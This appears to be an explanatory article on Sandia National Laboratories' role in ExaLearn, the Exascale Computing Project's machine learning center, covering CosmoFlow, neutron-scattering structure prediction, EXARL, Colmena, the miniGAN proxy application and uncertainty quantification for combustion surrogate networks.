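# Sandia National Laboratories in ExaLearn, the Exascale Computing Project's machine learning center

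## What was ExaLearn, and who took part from Sandia?

Sandia National Laboratories is a multimission laboratory that a Honeywell subsidiary runs for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for the country's nuclear weapons. From 2018, Sandia was one of eight laboratories in ExaLearn, a center for machine learning on the largest scientific supercomputers. ExaLearn was part of the Exascale Computing Project (ECP), a joint effort of the NNSA and the department's Office of Science. ECP prepared applications, software and hardware for exascale computers, which do at least 10^18 operations a second. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory dates the project from 2016 to 2024.

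Much of the Exascale Computing Project's work followed a method called co-design, in which hardware makers, software developers and the scientists who write applications work at the same time, so that each group's needs shape what the others build. The project's *Co-design* page describes centers organized around "motifs", patterns of computation and communication that many applications share. For example, one center worked on particle simulations and another on graph algorithms.

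*ECP Announces New Co-design Center to Focus on Exascale Machine Learning Technologies*, a July 20, 2018 news release from the Exascale Computing Project, introduced ExaLearn as the sixth co-design center. *AI Technologies Overview*, a set of slides by ExaLearn's leader, Alexander, dates the first discussions to April 2018, the proposal to June and the kickoff to September.

Francis Alexander of Brookhaven National Laboratory led the center, and each of the other seven laboratories had its own lead: Ian Foster at Argonne, Peter Nugent at Lawrence Berkeley, Brian Van Essen at Lawrence Livermore, Aric Hagberg at Los Alamos, David Womble at Oak Ridge, James Ang at Pacific Northwest and Michael Wolf at Sandia. The Exascale Computing Project's 2021 poster, *ExaLearn*, lists Christine Sweeney instead of Hagberg and Sudip Seal instead of Womble. The project's closing page on the center, *Exascale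 Machine Learning Technologies*, also lists Princeton University as a collaborator.

The center's 2021 overview paper, by Alexander, Ang and colleagues, in *Co-design Center for Exascale Machine Learning Technologies (ExaLearn)*, states four goals:

1. Reduce the risk that ECP's application teams ran in developing machine learning software, by studying the main performance trade-offs for them.
2. Produce high-performance implementations of learning methods.
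3. Make those methods simple and efficient to integrate with scientific applications.
4. Contribute to the co-design of exascale applications, software and hardware.

The team also decided not to duplicate what existing packages offered, to build in knowledge of physics and chemistry where it could, and to quantify the uncertainty of its predictions.

ExaLearn divided its work into four classes of learning problem (surrogate models, inverse problems, control and design) and tried each on a different scientific application. The results below date from 2019 to 2021 and came from other laboratories, while Sandia made a separate contribution during the same period.

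### Surrogate models: simulated universes

A surrogate model is a fast learned model that stands in for an expensive simulation. ExaLearn chose cosmology as its test case. Astronomers can observe only one universe, so they interpret their measurements by comparing them with simulated universes, and each simulation takes a lot of computer time. Alexander (2021) estimated in *ExaLearn 2021* that future surveys would need thousands, if not millions, of exascale-sized simulations.

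The training data consisted of 10,017 simulated universes. Each is a cube of 512×512×512 cells, with the number of matter particles in each cell recorded at four moments in cosmic history. The universes differ in four parameters: the proportion of matter, the Hubble constant (today's rate of expansion), the strength of clumping and a number describing how the early fluctuations vary with scale.

Two kinds of network used these data. ExaGAN, a surrogate in the strict sense, generates new images of the universe. CosmoFlow works in the opposite direction, estimating the four parameters behind a simulated universe. That is technically an inverse problem, though ExaLearn grouped it with surrogates. *The Case for Strong Scaling in Deep Learning* (Oyama, Maruyama and colleagues, 2020) notes that an accurate CosmoFlow network offers a quick way to check the quality of a surrogate's output.

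The obstacle to training CosmoFlow was memory. The usual way to train on many processors is data parallelism, in which every processor holds a copy of the network and processes whole training examples. But training on one full cube took 52.7 gibibytes of memory, and each graphics processor (GPU) on the Livermore machine had 16 gigabytes. Earlier researchers had worked around this limit by cutting each cube into 64 blocks of 128×128×128 cells, which prevents the network from detecting any structure longer than a block.

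Oyama and colleagues split each cube across several GPUs, a form of model parallelism. Neighboring GPUs exchange the cells along their shared boundaries to keep the calculation correct, and each process reads only its own piece of the data file. The team combined this with data parallelism, so that several groups of GPUs each worked on a different cube. They built all of this into LBANN, Livermore's deep learning toolkit.

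The error fell as the cubes grew. Alexander and colleagues report the errors twice in their overview paper, as test errors in the text and as validation errors in a plot, and the two sets agree closely. All are mean squared errors on parameters rescaled to the range −1 to 1.

| Training cube | Batch normalization | Test error (text) | Lowest validation error (plot) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128×128×128 | no | not given | 0.0441 |
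| 256×256×256 | no | 0.0169 | 0.0165 |
| 512×512×512 | no | 0.00727 | 0.0075 |
| 512×512×512 | yes | 0.00445 | 0.0044 |

Oyama and colleagues describe the gain as an order of magnitude, which is right for the first row compared with the last. But the last network used both larger cubes and batch normalization, a technique that rescales the values passing between layers during training. Cube size alone accounts for about a sixfold drop. No run used batch normalization on the small cubes, so it is hard to divide the rest of the gain between the two changes. Expressed as the typical error on a parameter, the improvement was from about 0.21 to about 0.07, on a scale 2 units wide.

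ExaGAN was at an earlier stage. It is a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network produces synthetic data and a second is trained to distinguish it from real data. It worked on flat slices of the cubes. The first versions did badly on the brightest pixels, where matter is densest, so the team gave the second network an extra copy of each image, scaled to emphasize those pixels. They also penalized the first network when its images differed from the simulations in power spectrum, a measure of how strongly matter clumps at each distance. After these changes, the synthetic slices closely matched the simulated ones in both pixel brightness and power spectrum.

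It is harder for such a network to produce images for parameter values it was not trained on. The Exascale Computing Project poster describes a version trained at three settings of the clumping parameter (0.5, 0.8 and 1.1) that then produced images for 0.65. The brightness histogram of these images matched that of simulations the team had held back. This is encouraging, but it covers only one parameter in small two-dimensional images, and the team was still building the three-dimensional version.

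In *Delivering Exascale Machine Learning Algorithms and Tools for Scientific Research*, an interview recorded in November 2019, Nugent told Gibson that his Berkeley team had set up the surrogate project and its method. Van Essen's team at Livermore implemented it.

### Inverse problems: crystal structure from neutron scattering

In an inverse problem, a scientist has a measurement and wants to find the structure or parameters that produced it. ExaLearn's example came from the Spallation Neutron Source at Oak Ridge, where researchers fire neutrons at a material and record how they scatter. The resulting curve, a Bragg profile, depends on how the atoms repeat in the crystal.

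Working out a crystal's structure from its neutron scattering profile is slow. The analyst guesses a structure, computes the profile it would produce, compares that with the measured profile, then adjusts the guess and repeats the process. This routinely takes days or even weeks, according to *Structure Prediction from Neutron Scattering Profiles*, by Garcia-Cardona, Kannan and colleagues. They wanted a trained network that would predict the structure in one step.

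Their material was barium titanate, and they considered three symmetry classes: cubic, tetragonal and trigonal. In a cubic crystal one length fixes the repeating unit. A tetragonal crystal needs two lengths, and a trigonal one needs a length and an angle. Labeled measurements are scarce, so the team computed training profiles with standard crystallography software: 1,000 cubic, 160,400 tetragonal and 47,719 trigonal. (The 2021 overview paper prints the last two counts the wrong way round in its table.)

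Because the number of unknowns differs, the team tried two kinds of model. In a class-conditional model, a classifier identifies the symmetry class, and then a separate model trained for that class estimates the lengths and angles. An integrated model predicts the class, both lengths and the angle in a single task. Garcia-Cardona and colleagues concluded that the integrated models did better.

The errors in the overview paper support a weaker claim, that the choice of learning method seems to have mattered at least as much as whether the task was split. Alexander and colleagues report a mean squared error of 1.66 × 10⁻⁵ over four outputs for the best integrated model, which was built on an autoencoder (a network that compresses its input and reconstructs it). The better class-conditional network did about as well, with errors between about 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ and 2.7 × 10⁻⁵, depending on the parameter.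 An integrated model made of random forests did clearly worse, at 12.4 × 10⁻⁵.

The team checked predictions against real measurements from Oak Ridge, but the models covered only three of the seven crystal classes. Even barium titanate may need a fourth. The group's first paper on the subject, *Learning to Predict Material Structure from Neutron Scattering Data* by Garcia-Cardona, Kannan and colleagues, lists a fourth phase, orthorhombic, among the states the samples passed through between 100 and 460 kelvin, and the three-class models have no label for it.

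The authors of both papers worked at Los Alamos and Oak Ridge, and Alexander lists Oak Ridge's Seal as the team's contact.

### Control: annealing block copolymers

In ExaLearn, control meant learning a policy that chooses successive actions in an experiment or simulation. The project used reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent takes an action, observes the new state of the system and receives a numerical reward. Over many attempts, the agent adjusts its policy to collect more reward.

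The test problem concerned block copolymers, materials whose long molecules join chemically different segments. When heated, the segments arrange themselves into regular patterns. The material can get stuck in an unwanted pattern, and Alexander and colleagues write that reaching a particular target often takes hundreds of experimental trials. Schram's *Reinforcement Learning for Controls* describes experiments at X-ray light sources in which researchers adjust the temperature to steer the material toward a chosen pattern. The agent had to learn a temperature schedule that would do this.

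The team wrote EXARL, the Easily eXtendable Architecture for Reinforcement Learning, to run this kind of learning on a supercomputer. A user can swap the environment (the simulation being controlled), the agent, or the workflow that connects them without rewriting the other two. For example, a chemist can supply a simulation and keep the same learning algorithm.

When EXARL runs, it divides the work between one learner and many actors. The learner holds the main network and hands out episodes, each a complete attempt at the task. An actor has its own copy of the network. It uses the copy to pick an action, advances the simulation one step, notes the reward and carries on to the end of the episode. From these records the actor computes training targets with the Bellman equation, which in its common form reads

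Q(s, a) = r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

Here Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s, r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The actor sends its targets to the learner, which trains the main network on them and returns updated weights. Alexander and colleagues contrast this with two earlier systems, IMPALA and SEED. EXARL's actors do the Bellman calculations themselves, in parallel, which spreads the load evenly among them.

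In simulation, the learning converged for patterns both in and out of equilibrium, and a three-dimensional version ran on 32 nodes of the Summit supercomputer. These results showed that the problem suits reinforcement learning, but not how many trials the method would save in a real experiment.

*EXARL* (Ramakrishnaiah, Schram and colleagues, 2020) lists contacts at Los Alamos and Pacific Northwest. Los Alamos also presented the work to physicists in the talk *Scalable Frameworks for Reinforcement Learning for Control of Self-Assembling Materials* (Sweeney, Welch and Schram, 2021).

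### Design: the search for battery electrolytes

In a design problem, the scientist wants a molecule or structure with certain properties, such as a better electrolyte, and has to decide which candidates to simulate or test next. Materials scientists sometimes call this "inverse design", which makes it sound like the neutron problem, but ExaLearn treated the two as separate classes with separate methods. In the neutron problem, scientists use a measurement to find the structure a barium titanate crystal already has, whereas in a design problem there is no measurement to explain and the material may not exist yet.

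An electrolyte sits between the electrodes of a battery. It must let ions through and block electrons, and it should neither catch fire nor break down quickly. Quantum chemistry simulations can estimate such properties, but they take a lot of computing time. *Colmena* (Ward, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2021) describes a test in which one simulation typically took six node-hours (a node-hour is an hour on one node, a single computer within the supercomputer). Simulating all 100,000 molecules on the list would have taken about 600,000 node-hours, whereas a trained network could score the whole list in about 0.3 node-hours.

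Colmena is the software that lets the two work together. Its user writes a program, the Thinker, containing the rules for what to do next. A Task Server passes the resulting jobs to Workers across the supercomputer, and the results come back to the Thinker. In the electrolyte search the cycle went like this:

1. A group of 16 networks predicted each molecule's ionization potential, the energy needed to remove an electron from it. The spread among their predictions served as a measure of uncertainty.
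2. The Thinker ranked the molecules by prediction plus uncertainty, so that both promising and poorly understood ones came near the top.
3. Workers simulated the molecules at the head of the list.
4. After every eight successful simulations, the networks trained again on the enlarged data and the Thinker ranked the list afresh.

Ward and colleagues compared three ways of choosing molecules, counting a molecule as a success if its ionization potential was above 10 volts. Random choice succeeded 0.5% of the time. Using networks trained once, at the start, accounted for most of the improvement, raising the success rate to 64%, and retraining them during the run raised it to 78%.

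These rates leave out the 2,563 simulations that the first networks had already learned from, nearly five times the 537 that the team submitted during a run. As Ward and colleagues acknowledge, the search also optimized a single property over a fixed list. A usable electrolyte needs several suitable properties at once. The test demonstrated a search method but did not produce a new battery material. Ward and colleagues were from Argonne and the University of Chicago.

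During the COVID-19 pandemic, the design team turned to drug molecules. Researchers from Pacific Northwest and Argonne compared two systems for generating candidate drugs against the coronavirus. One used reinforcement learning and produced tens of thousands of optimized molecules. The other, an autoencoder trained on known compounds, produced only hundreds in the same time, but its molecules looked more like drugs and would be easier to make. Alexander concluded that the systems generate far more molecules than anyone can validate.

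### The Sandia participants

The overview paper lists 47 authors, five of them with Sandia affiliations: Michael Wolf, J. Austin Ellis, Sivasankaran Rajamanickam, Tiernan Casey and Bert Debusschere. Wolf was Sandia's lead from the founding announcement in 2018 through the 2021 poster. The other four worked in pairs on topics that spanned the four classes.

Ellis and Rajamanickam wrote miniGAN, a small program that imitates the computing behavior of larger ones, including the cosmology networks. Engineers can use such a program, called a proxy application, to test hardware and software. Casey and Debusschere applied the center's rule about uncertainty by studying how far one can trust a neural network that replaces part of a combustion simulation.

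No Sandia name appears on the CosmoFlow scaling study, the two neutron papers, EXARL or Colmena, and according to Gibson's interview, the surrogate work was done at Berkeley and Livermore. Sandia's role can look larger than it was because its staff co-wrote the paper that reports all four sets of results, and the 2021 poster carries a Sandia document number. Sandia's own catalogue entry for Alexander and colleagues names only Casey, Wolf and Rajamanickam. It omits Ellis, who co-wrote miniGAN, and Debusschere, who worked with Casey on the combustion models, so relying on it could lead a reader to understate Sandia's part.

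## What is miniGAN, and how well did it do its job?

miniGAN is a small open-source program that trains a generative adversarial network so that engineers can measure how well a computer handles that kind of work. Ellis and Rajamanickam released it in February 2020, about a year after they studied what ECP's scientists needed from machine learning. It was the first machine learning proxy in ECP's main suite of proxy applications. But the public version lacked several features that they had planned, and there is little published evidence that hardware companies or outside researchers used it.

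### What the applications needed

Ellis and Rajamanickam looked at three ECP applications in *Understanding the Machine Learning Needs of ECP Applications* (2019). They found that larger batches raised throughput, the number of examples processed per second, but produced networks that were less accurate and generalized worse to new data. A batch is the group of training examples that a network processes before it adjusts its weights, the numbers it learns.

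Data parallelism tends to enlarge the batch, because each added processor adds its own share of examples. If 64 processors each take 32 images, the batch is 2,048 images. In one pass through a training set of 100,000 images, one processor alone would adjust the weights 3,125 times, while the 64 together would do so only about 49 times. Having fewer adjustments is one reason large batches can hurt accuracy. Giving each processor fewer images would keep the batch small but leave a fast GPU with too little work.

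With model parallelism, several processors can work on the same example, so the batch need not grow as processors are added. Ellis and Rajamanickam planned a proxy application that would combine model parallelism with data parallelism. Elsewhere in ExaLearn, Oyama and colleagues built this combination for the cosmology cubes. Alexander and colleagues report that with the batch fixed at 16 cubes, training ran 1.98 times as fast on 512 GPUs as on 128. Training was slower on 2,048 GPUs than on 512, presumably because the GPUs spent too much time exchanging data.

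Three-dimensional convolution was the other concern. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights across its input, multiplying and adding at each position. Companies have worked mostly on flat images, and Ellis and Rajamanickam wrote that industry had not explored 3D convolution as thoroughly.

For example, a 512×512 image with 4 bytes per value takes 1 mebibyte (MiB) of memory, while a 512×512×512 cube takes 512 MiB. The number of multiplications grows even more, because a 3×3 grid of weights needs 9 at each position and a 3×3×3 grid needs 27. One pass over the cube therefore takes 1,536 times as many multiplications as one pass over the image.

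The planned proxy was to represent two ECP projects: ExaSky, which simulates the universe, and EXAALT, which simulates materials atom by atom.

### Why hardware makers use proxy applications

Engineers use a proxy application when the real program is too large or too confusing, as David Richards of Livermore, who led the proxy team, explained in the Exascale Computing Project's *Picking the Best Set of Proxy Apps to Represent ECP Applications*. For example, a company may want to test a chip design in a simulator that runs far more slowly than the finished chip, where a full cosmology code could take far too long to run.

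The company could instead time a single mathematical routine. That is easy but reveals little about how the routines, the compiler and the network between processors affect one another. Alexander and colleagues describe a proxy application as a compromise between such simple tests and the full program. They also note that few existing proxies represented machine learning. ExaLearn wanted machine learning proxies for its work with the PathForward vendors, which ECP paid to develop hardware.

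Machine learning proxies differ from the older kind, which imitate simulations. Richards, Alexeev and colleagues (2020), in *FY20 Proxy App Suite Release*, give three reasons:

- The author of a simulation proxy usually simplifies the algorithm. In machine learning the data may matter more, so the author may have to simplify the data instead.
- Proxy authors normally avoid outside software, to make their programs easy to build on any machine. Machine learning programs depend on large frameworks such as PyTorch and TensorFlow.
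- Machine learning methods go out of date quickly, so a proxy has to change with them.

The first two points apply clearly to miniGAN. In *miniGAN*, the README that accompanies the code, Ellis and Rajamanickam offer random values (the default) or a generated set of "bird" images as training data, so users don't need to obtain a terabyte of simulated universes. Dependencies required separate instructions for Summit, the Oak Ridge supercomputer. They had not got the program working there with the standard Python installation tools, so they told users to load an IBM package instead.

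Random data are good enough for timing, because a network does almost the same arithmetic whatever the values are. But random data contain no structure to learn, so a run with the default data could not show the loss of accuracy from large batches that Ellis and Rajamanickam had found in 2019.

### One training step

A GAN contains a generator, G, which turns a list of random numbers, z, into a synthetic map, and a discriminator, D, which gives any map a score between 0 and 1. The score is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the map is real. In the standard form, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014, the two networks compete over one quantity:

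min over G, max over D: E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

Here x is a real map and E means the average over many maps. The discriminator is trained to make the quantity large by scoring real maps near 1 and synthetic maps near 0. The generator is trained to make it small by producing maps that the discriminator scores near 1.

With 64 processors and 32 real maps on each, a standard training step goes like this:

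1. On each processor, the generator produces 32 synthetic maps.
2. The discriminator scores the real and synthetic maps. Its loss, a measure of how badly it did, is the average of −log D(x) − log(1 − D(G(z))).
3. The processor computes the gradient, which gives the effect on the loss of a small change in each of the discriminator's weights.
4. Horovod, a library from Uber for training on many processors, averages the 64 gradients. Every copy of the discriminator then makes the same adjustment.
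5. The discriminator scores synthetic maps again, this time to train the generator. The generator's loss is the average of −log D(G(z)). Horovod averages the gradients of this loss too, and every copy of the generator makes the same adjustment.

Suppose the discriminator scores a real map 0.9 and a synthetic one 0.2. The discriminator's loss is −ln 0.9 − ln 0.8, or about 0.33, and the generator's is −ln 0.2, or about 1.61. If the discriminator could no longer tell the two apart and scored both 0.5, its loss would rise to 1.39 and the generator's would fall to 0.69.

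The generator's loss in step 5 differs slightly from its part of the original formula, log(1 − D(G(z))). Early in training, the discriminator easily spots synthetic maps. If it gives a synthetic map a score of 0.01, the original formula passes back a signal of size 0.01 from the discriminator's final output, while the replacement passes back 0.99. Both signals push the generator in the same direction, but the larger one is strong enough for it to learn.

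Such a step tests several parts of a computer at once. The layers need fast arithmetic and plenty of memory, and averaging the gradients twice per step needs a fast network. Richards and colleagues add that GANs involve a greater variety of layers and training conditions than standard neural networks, which makes them useful for a proxy.

### Portable kernels

Ellis and Rajamanickam also wanted to use Sandia's mathematical software in machine learning. Code written for one maker's GPUs often does not run on another's. This was a pressing problem for ECP, because Summit had Nvidia GPUs, while the exascale machines Frontier and Aurora were to use GPUs from AMD and Intel, respectively. Kokkos, a programming system developed at Sandia, lets programmers write a routine once and compile it for each kind of processor. Kokkos Kernels is a library of mathematical routines, or kernels, written this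 way.

PyTorch lets a programmer swap in such routines by supplying two functions for a layer, one that computes its output and one that computes its gradients, without rewriting the rest of the network. The plan was for a miniGAN user to run the training step with a routine from Kokkos Kernels, then with the chip maker's own routine, and compare the times. If the portable Kokkos Kernels routine was nearly as fast, machine learning programs would be easier to move to new hardware.

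Accounts differ on how far miniGAN got with portable kernels. *miniGAN*, the Department of Energy's record of the software (Ellis and Rajamanickam, 2020), states that the program relies on Kokkos and Kokkos Kernels. *ECP Report* (Ang, Sweeney and colleagues, April 2020) says only that users could plug such kernels in. *miniGAN*, a milestone report from July 2020 (Ellis, 2020), claims the first use of portable kernels within PyTorch and Horovod.

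In the README, however, Ellis and Rajamanickam put Kokkos Kernels under the heading "Experimental!", with only the words "In development" beneath it. Similarly, the installation recipe in *Horovod (#15380)*, from the scientific software installer Spack, lists PyTorch, Horovod and several other Python packages as requirements for version 1.0.0, but neither Kokkos nor Kokkos Kernels.

Most likely, Sandia demonstrated the kernels in an internal or experimental version. The README included no instructions for repeating the demonstration, so hardware makers did not get the ready comparison promised in the plan.

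There are few public measurements either. The README's "Benchmarks" section contains only "Coming soon". Ellis's milestone report includes scaling results for work similar to ExaGAN's and a profile of the parts of GAN training, but Sandia's publications page has only the abstract, which gives no numerical results.

A profile would have helped a chip designer decide whether to improve the network as well as the arithmetic. If averaging gradients over the network took 30% of a training step and arithmetic took the other 70%, for example, doubling the speed of the arithmetic would cut the step to 65% of its original time, and no improvement to the arithmetic alone could cut it below 30%.

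### The plan and the release

| Planned in 2019 | Released or reported in 2020 |
|---|---|
| ExaSky and EXAALT as target applications | CosmoFlow, ExaGAN and ExaWind as target applications |
| Data and model parallelism together | Data parallelism through Horovod; no instructions for model parallelism |
| Optimized 3D convolutions | 2D and 3D maps; no optimization described in the README |
| Portable kernels in machine learning code | A demonstration reported in July; "In development" in the README |

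The targets changed less for cosmology than for materials. CosmoFlow and ExaGAN kept ExaSky's subject, but ExaWind, ECP's project to simulate wind farms, replaced the materials project, EXAALT. A GAN that produces maps is an odd proxy for a program that calculates forces between atoms. The proxy team later turned to a separate program, miniGAP, for that kind of learning.

Of the three new targets, ExaGAN is the closest to miniGAN. The Exascale Computing Project's *miniGAN* catalog entry lists ExaGAN as the parent application, and CosmoFlow and ExaWind as related ones. CosmoFlow is not a GAN, but its network, like a discriminator, reduces a large map to a few numbers. None of the published descriptions explains which of ExaWind's calculations miniGAN imitates.

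Even the match between miniGAN and ExaGAN is uncertain. According to Alexander and colleagues, ExaGAN's two-dimensional version used TensorFlow and Keras, and the team was building the three-dimensional one in LBANN, Livermore's toolkit. Ellis and Rajamanickam's README covers only PyTorch, so a timing from miniGAN would partly reflect a framework that ExaGAN did not use.

The Exascale Computing Project's proxy team later worked on a way to assess a proxy's fidelity to its parent application, using a "fingerprint" that each application generates when it runs. The team advised hardware designers to use only proxies built to match their parents in computation, memory use and communication. The team's suite reports include no such assessment of miniGAN.

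### From the main suite to the machine learning suite

miniGAN entered the main ECP Proxy Application Suite in version 3.0. Ang and colleagues call it the first machine learning proxy there, while noting that CANDLE, ECP's cancer project, had already released some benchmarks of its own.

It did not stay long. Richards and colleagues judged that one GAN was far from enough to represent the variety of machine learning in science. When they released version 4.0 of the main suite in the fall of 2020, its 14 programs did not include miniGAN. They had moved it to a new suite for machine learning, with four others:

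- miniRL, a reinforcement learning proxy based on EXARL.
- CRADL, which uses a trained network inside a fluid simulation.
- Cosmoflow-Benchmark, which trains a version of CosmoFlow.
- MLPerf-DeepCam, which finds extreme weather in climate simulations.

The move grouped miniGAN with more suitable programs, but it also reduced the need for miniGAN, because anyone interested in CosmoFlow could now run a benchmark of CosmoFlow itself.

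miniGAN was still in the machine learning suite two years later. Cook, Aaziz and colleagues (2022), in *FY22 Proxy App Suite Release*, report a new learning method for miniRL and two additions to the suite, bringing the total to seven, but no new work on miniGAN.

### Who used it?

Sandia intended hardware makers to use miniGAN. In the software record, Ellis and Rajamanickam write that ECP's vendors will receive it as part of co-design. Ang and colleagues' report has "Vendor Interactions" in its title, but its abstract names no company that ran the program and no design decision it influenced. Companies often keep such tests private, so some may have tried it without publishing anything.

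miniGAN appears in a few places outside the project. The Japanese research institute RIKEN includes it in its *List of Open Source Software which can be built on Fugaku*, its supercomputer. This is weak evidence of use. RIKEN warns that a listed package may not work properly, and Spack's recipe for miniGAN only copies the files into place, so the installation can succeed even if the program doesn't start. The software index Ecosyste.ms lists one version of miniGAN, one other package that depends on it and one star, GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark.

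*Preparing for the Future* (2022), a paper on rethinking proxy applications, cites Ang and colleagues' report, so researchers did notice the project, though a citation is not a test of the software. Ellis and Rajamanickam built miniGAN for studies like *Architectural Requirements for Deep Learning*, which examines how efficiently computers run scientific networks. But that study used CosmoFlow and DeepCAM from MLPerf HPC, a set of industry-standard benchmarks, along with the image classifier ResNet-50.

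## How did the Sandia researchers measure uncertainty in learned combustion models?

Tiernan Casey and Bert Debusschere began by measuring how a neural network's errors changed as they gave it more training data. ExaLearn then tried three methods that estimate the uncertainty of each prediction: Monte Carlo dropout, variational inference and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. The center published a plot made with Monte Carlo dropout, but no numerical comparison of the methods.

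### Why use a network inside a combustion simulation?

A combustion simulation divides an engine or a burner into small cells and calculates what happens in each cell at each time step. Some of the quantities it needs, such as the laminar flame speed, come from smaller models called submodels. The laminar flame speed is the speed at which a smooth, flat flame moves into unburned gas, and it depends on the fuel, the ratio of fuel to air, the temperature and the pressure. A simulation with a million cells and 10,000 time steps would need ten billion flame speeds if it needed a new one in every cell at every step.

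Engineers can calculate such values in advance and look them up in a table, but the table grows quickly with the number of inputs. With 20 settings for each input, three inputs require 8,000 entries and six require 64 million. Even for simple problems, precomputed tables take a lot of memory and preparation, according to the conference abstract *Error control in neural network-coupled binary trees for complex manifold-based combustion models*. Alexander and colleagues wanted networks to replace both the tables and the repeated calculations.

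A network's average error is a poor guide to which of its predictions can be trusted. Suppose a network is wrong by 0.005 m/s on 980 test cases and by 0.25 m/s on the other 20. Its average error is about 0.01 m/s, which is small compared with flame speeds around 0.4 m/s. But if the 20 bad cases are all very lean mixtures, the network can't be trusted for designing a lean-burning engine. The average also doesn't measure how accurate the network is under conditions outside the test data.

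### The 2019 study

In *Analysis of Neural Network Combustion Surrogate Models* (September 2019), Casey and Debusschere measured the networks' average accuracy on test data and checked how well they recovered "landmark statistics", summary quantities that matter to the user. The abstract does not specify these statistics, but a natural example would be the highest flame speed over all fuel-air ratios, which a network could underestimate even if it fit most of the curve well.

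They repeated both tests with increasing amounts of training data. If the error is still falling as data is added, more simulations should help. If it has leveled off, the cause may be the network's design or noise in the data, and more simulations of the same kind would waste computer time. The two errors need not level off together, so a network could have enough data for a good average but too little for an accurate peak.

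The abstract of *Analysis of Neural Network Combustion Surrogate Models* (2019) describes the work as "initial investigations" and gives no figures for the data, the networks or the errors. It does not mention ExaLearn, and the Department of Energy's record of the paper lists only the NNSA as sponsor.

The link to ExaLearn comes from Alexander's slides for the A.I. for Nuclear Physics Workshop, held March 4–6, 2020 (*Session Program*, 2020). A slide on ExaLearn's uncertainty work names Casey and Debusschere and describes the same two tests on a network for laminar flame speed. The center's 2021 overview paper does not credit the work in its uncertainty section to specific people. But Casey and Debusschere co-wrote the paper, and the section continues the flame-speed work, so it is very likely theirs, at least in part.

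### Two sources of uncertainty

Alexander's slide also described a longer-term aim of training networks to estimate a mean and a variance for each parameter, instead of a single value. The spread in the parameters would then produce a spread in each prediction.

This spread is meant to capture epistemic uncertainty, which comes from limited data or knowledge and could be reduced with more of either. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness or lost information, such as the limited precision of a sensor, and more data of the same kind cannot remove it. Pash, Hassanaly and Yellapantula (2024) illustrate the difference in *a priori Uncertainty Quantification of Reacting Turbulence Closure Models* with an artificial dataset. It has 50 points with little noise on one side, where epistemic uncertainty is high, and 500 points with a lot of noise on the other, where aleatoric uncertainty is high.

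The two add up to the total variance of a prediction:

total variance = average noise variance + variance of the mean prediction

The aleatoric part of the uncertainty is the average noise variance. The epistemic part is the variance of the mean prediction across all the networks that plausibly fit the data.

### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout began as a way to stop networks from memorizing their training data. At each training step, the computer switches off a random selection of the network's units, so the network cannot rely too heavily on any one of them. Normally all the units are back on when the network makes predictions. In 2016 Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani argued that leaving dropout on gives an approximate measure of uncertainty. Alexander and colleagues applied this idea to flame speeds:

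1. Train the network with dropout, on flame speeds from a combustion model with noise added.
2. Give the trained network one set of conditions and run it T times, switching off a different random selection of units each time.
3. Record the outputs, ŷ₁ to ŷ_T.
4. Calculate their mean and variance:

ȳ = (1/T) Σ ŷₜ

s² = (1/(T − 1)) Σ (ŷₜ − ȳ)²

Suppose five runs give these invented values: 0.38, 0.40, 0.41, 0.39 and 0.42 m/s. The mean is 0.40 m/s. The squared differences from the mean add up to 0.0010, so the variance is 0.00025 and the standard deviation, s, is about 0.016 m/s. The band within two standard deviations of the mean runs from about 0.37 to 0.43 m/s. In practice, a researcher would use many more than five runs.

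This band leaves out the noise in the data. If the noise had a standard deviation of 0.02 m/s, the total variance would be 0.00025 + 0.0004, and the band would widen to about 0.35 to 0.45 m/s. The band also leaves out any error in the combustion model that supplied the training data. If that model always overestimates flame speed by 10%, all five runs will learn the same error, and their results will still agree.

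A more basic problem is that the band's width depends partly on how often units are switched off, which the researcher chooses. If a unit adds 0.1 m/s to the output on average and its weight is held fixed, switching it off 10% of the time produces a standard deviation of about 0.033 m/s, while switching it off half the time produces 0.1 m/s, even though the flame is the same. Retraining at the new rate would change the weights but would not necessarily correct the band.

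Alexander and colleagues plotted the flame-speed predictions with a two-standard-deviation band for epistemic uncertainty. They proposed using such bands to compare network designs, decide how much training data to collect, examine predictions outside the range of the data and study the effect of mixing simulated with experimental data. They did not report how often the true flame speed fell inside the band, which a user would need to know before relying on it.

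### What does a cheaper approximation lose?

Bayesian methods treat the weights themselves as uncertain. They start with a prior, p(w), a probability distribution for the weights, w, before any data. The data, D, then turn it into a posterior:

p(w | D) ∝ p(D | w) p(w)

Sets of weights that fit the data well become more probable. A network can have thousands of weights or more, so calculating the posterior exactly is usually impossible.

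Variational inference replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution, q(w), and adjusts q to be as close to it as possible. In practice, the computer minimizes

KL[q(w) || p(w)] − E_q[log p(D | w)]

The first term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far q is from the prior. The second favors a q that gives more probability to weights that fit the data. Usually q gives each weight its own independent bell curve. This only doubles the number of values to learn, because each weight needs a mean and a variance, but it ignores any correlation between weights.

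Hamiltonian Monte Carlo keeps the correlations. It draws many sets of weights from the posterior by treating the current set as the position of a ball on a landscape, where low ground means high probability:

1. Give the ball a random push.
2. Follow its motion for a number of small steps, using the slope of the landscape to update its speed and direction.
3. Accept the new position with probability min(1, exp(H_old − H_new)), where H is the ball's total energy. Otherwise stay at the old position.
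4. Record the position and push again.

If the process runs long enough, the recorded positions follow the posterior. Each position is a complete set of weights, so the spread of their predictions gives the band. But each small step normally requires a pass through all the training data, so collecting 2,000 sets of weights at 50 steps each takes 100,000 passes.

Alexander and colleagues compared the two methods on the combustion submodels to see how losing the correlations affected the results. If two weights each have a true variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.9, the best independent approximation gives each a variance of 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. The variance is too small because variational inference heavily penalizes q for including combinations that the posterior makes very improbable. A wide, independent q would include many of these combinations, with one weight high and the other low.

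The effect on a prediction depends on how the network combines the weights:

| Prediction depends on | True variance | Variance from independent approximation |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the two weights | 3.8 | 0.38 |
| Difference between them | 0.2 | 0.38 |

For the sum, the approximation gives a tenth of the true variance, so the band is less than a third as wide as it should be. For the difference, the band is too wide, so widening every band by the same factor can't fix the problem.

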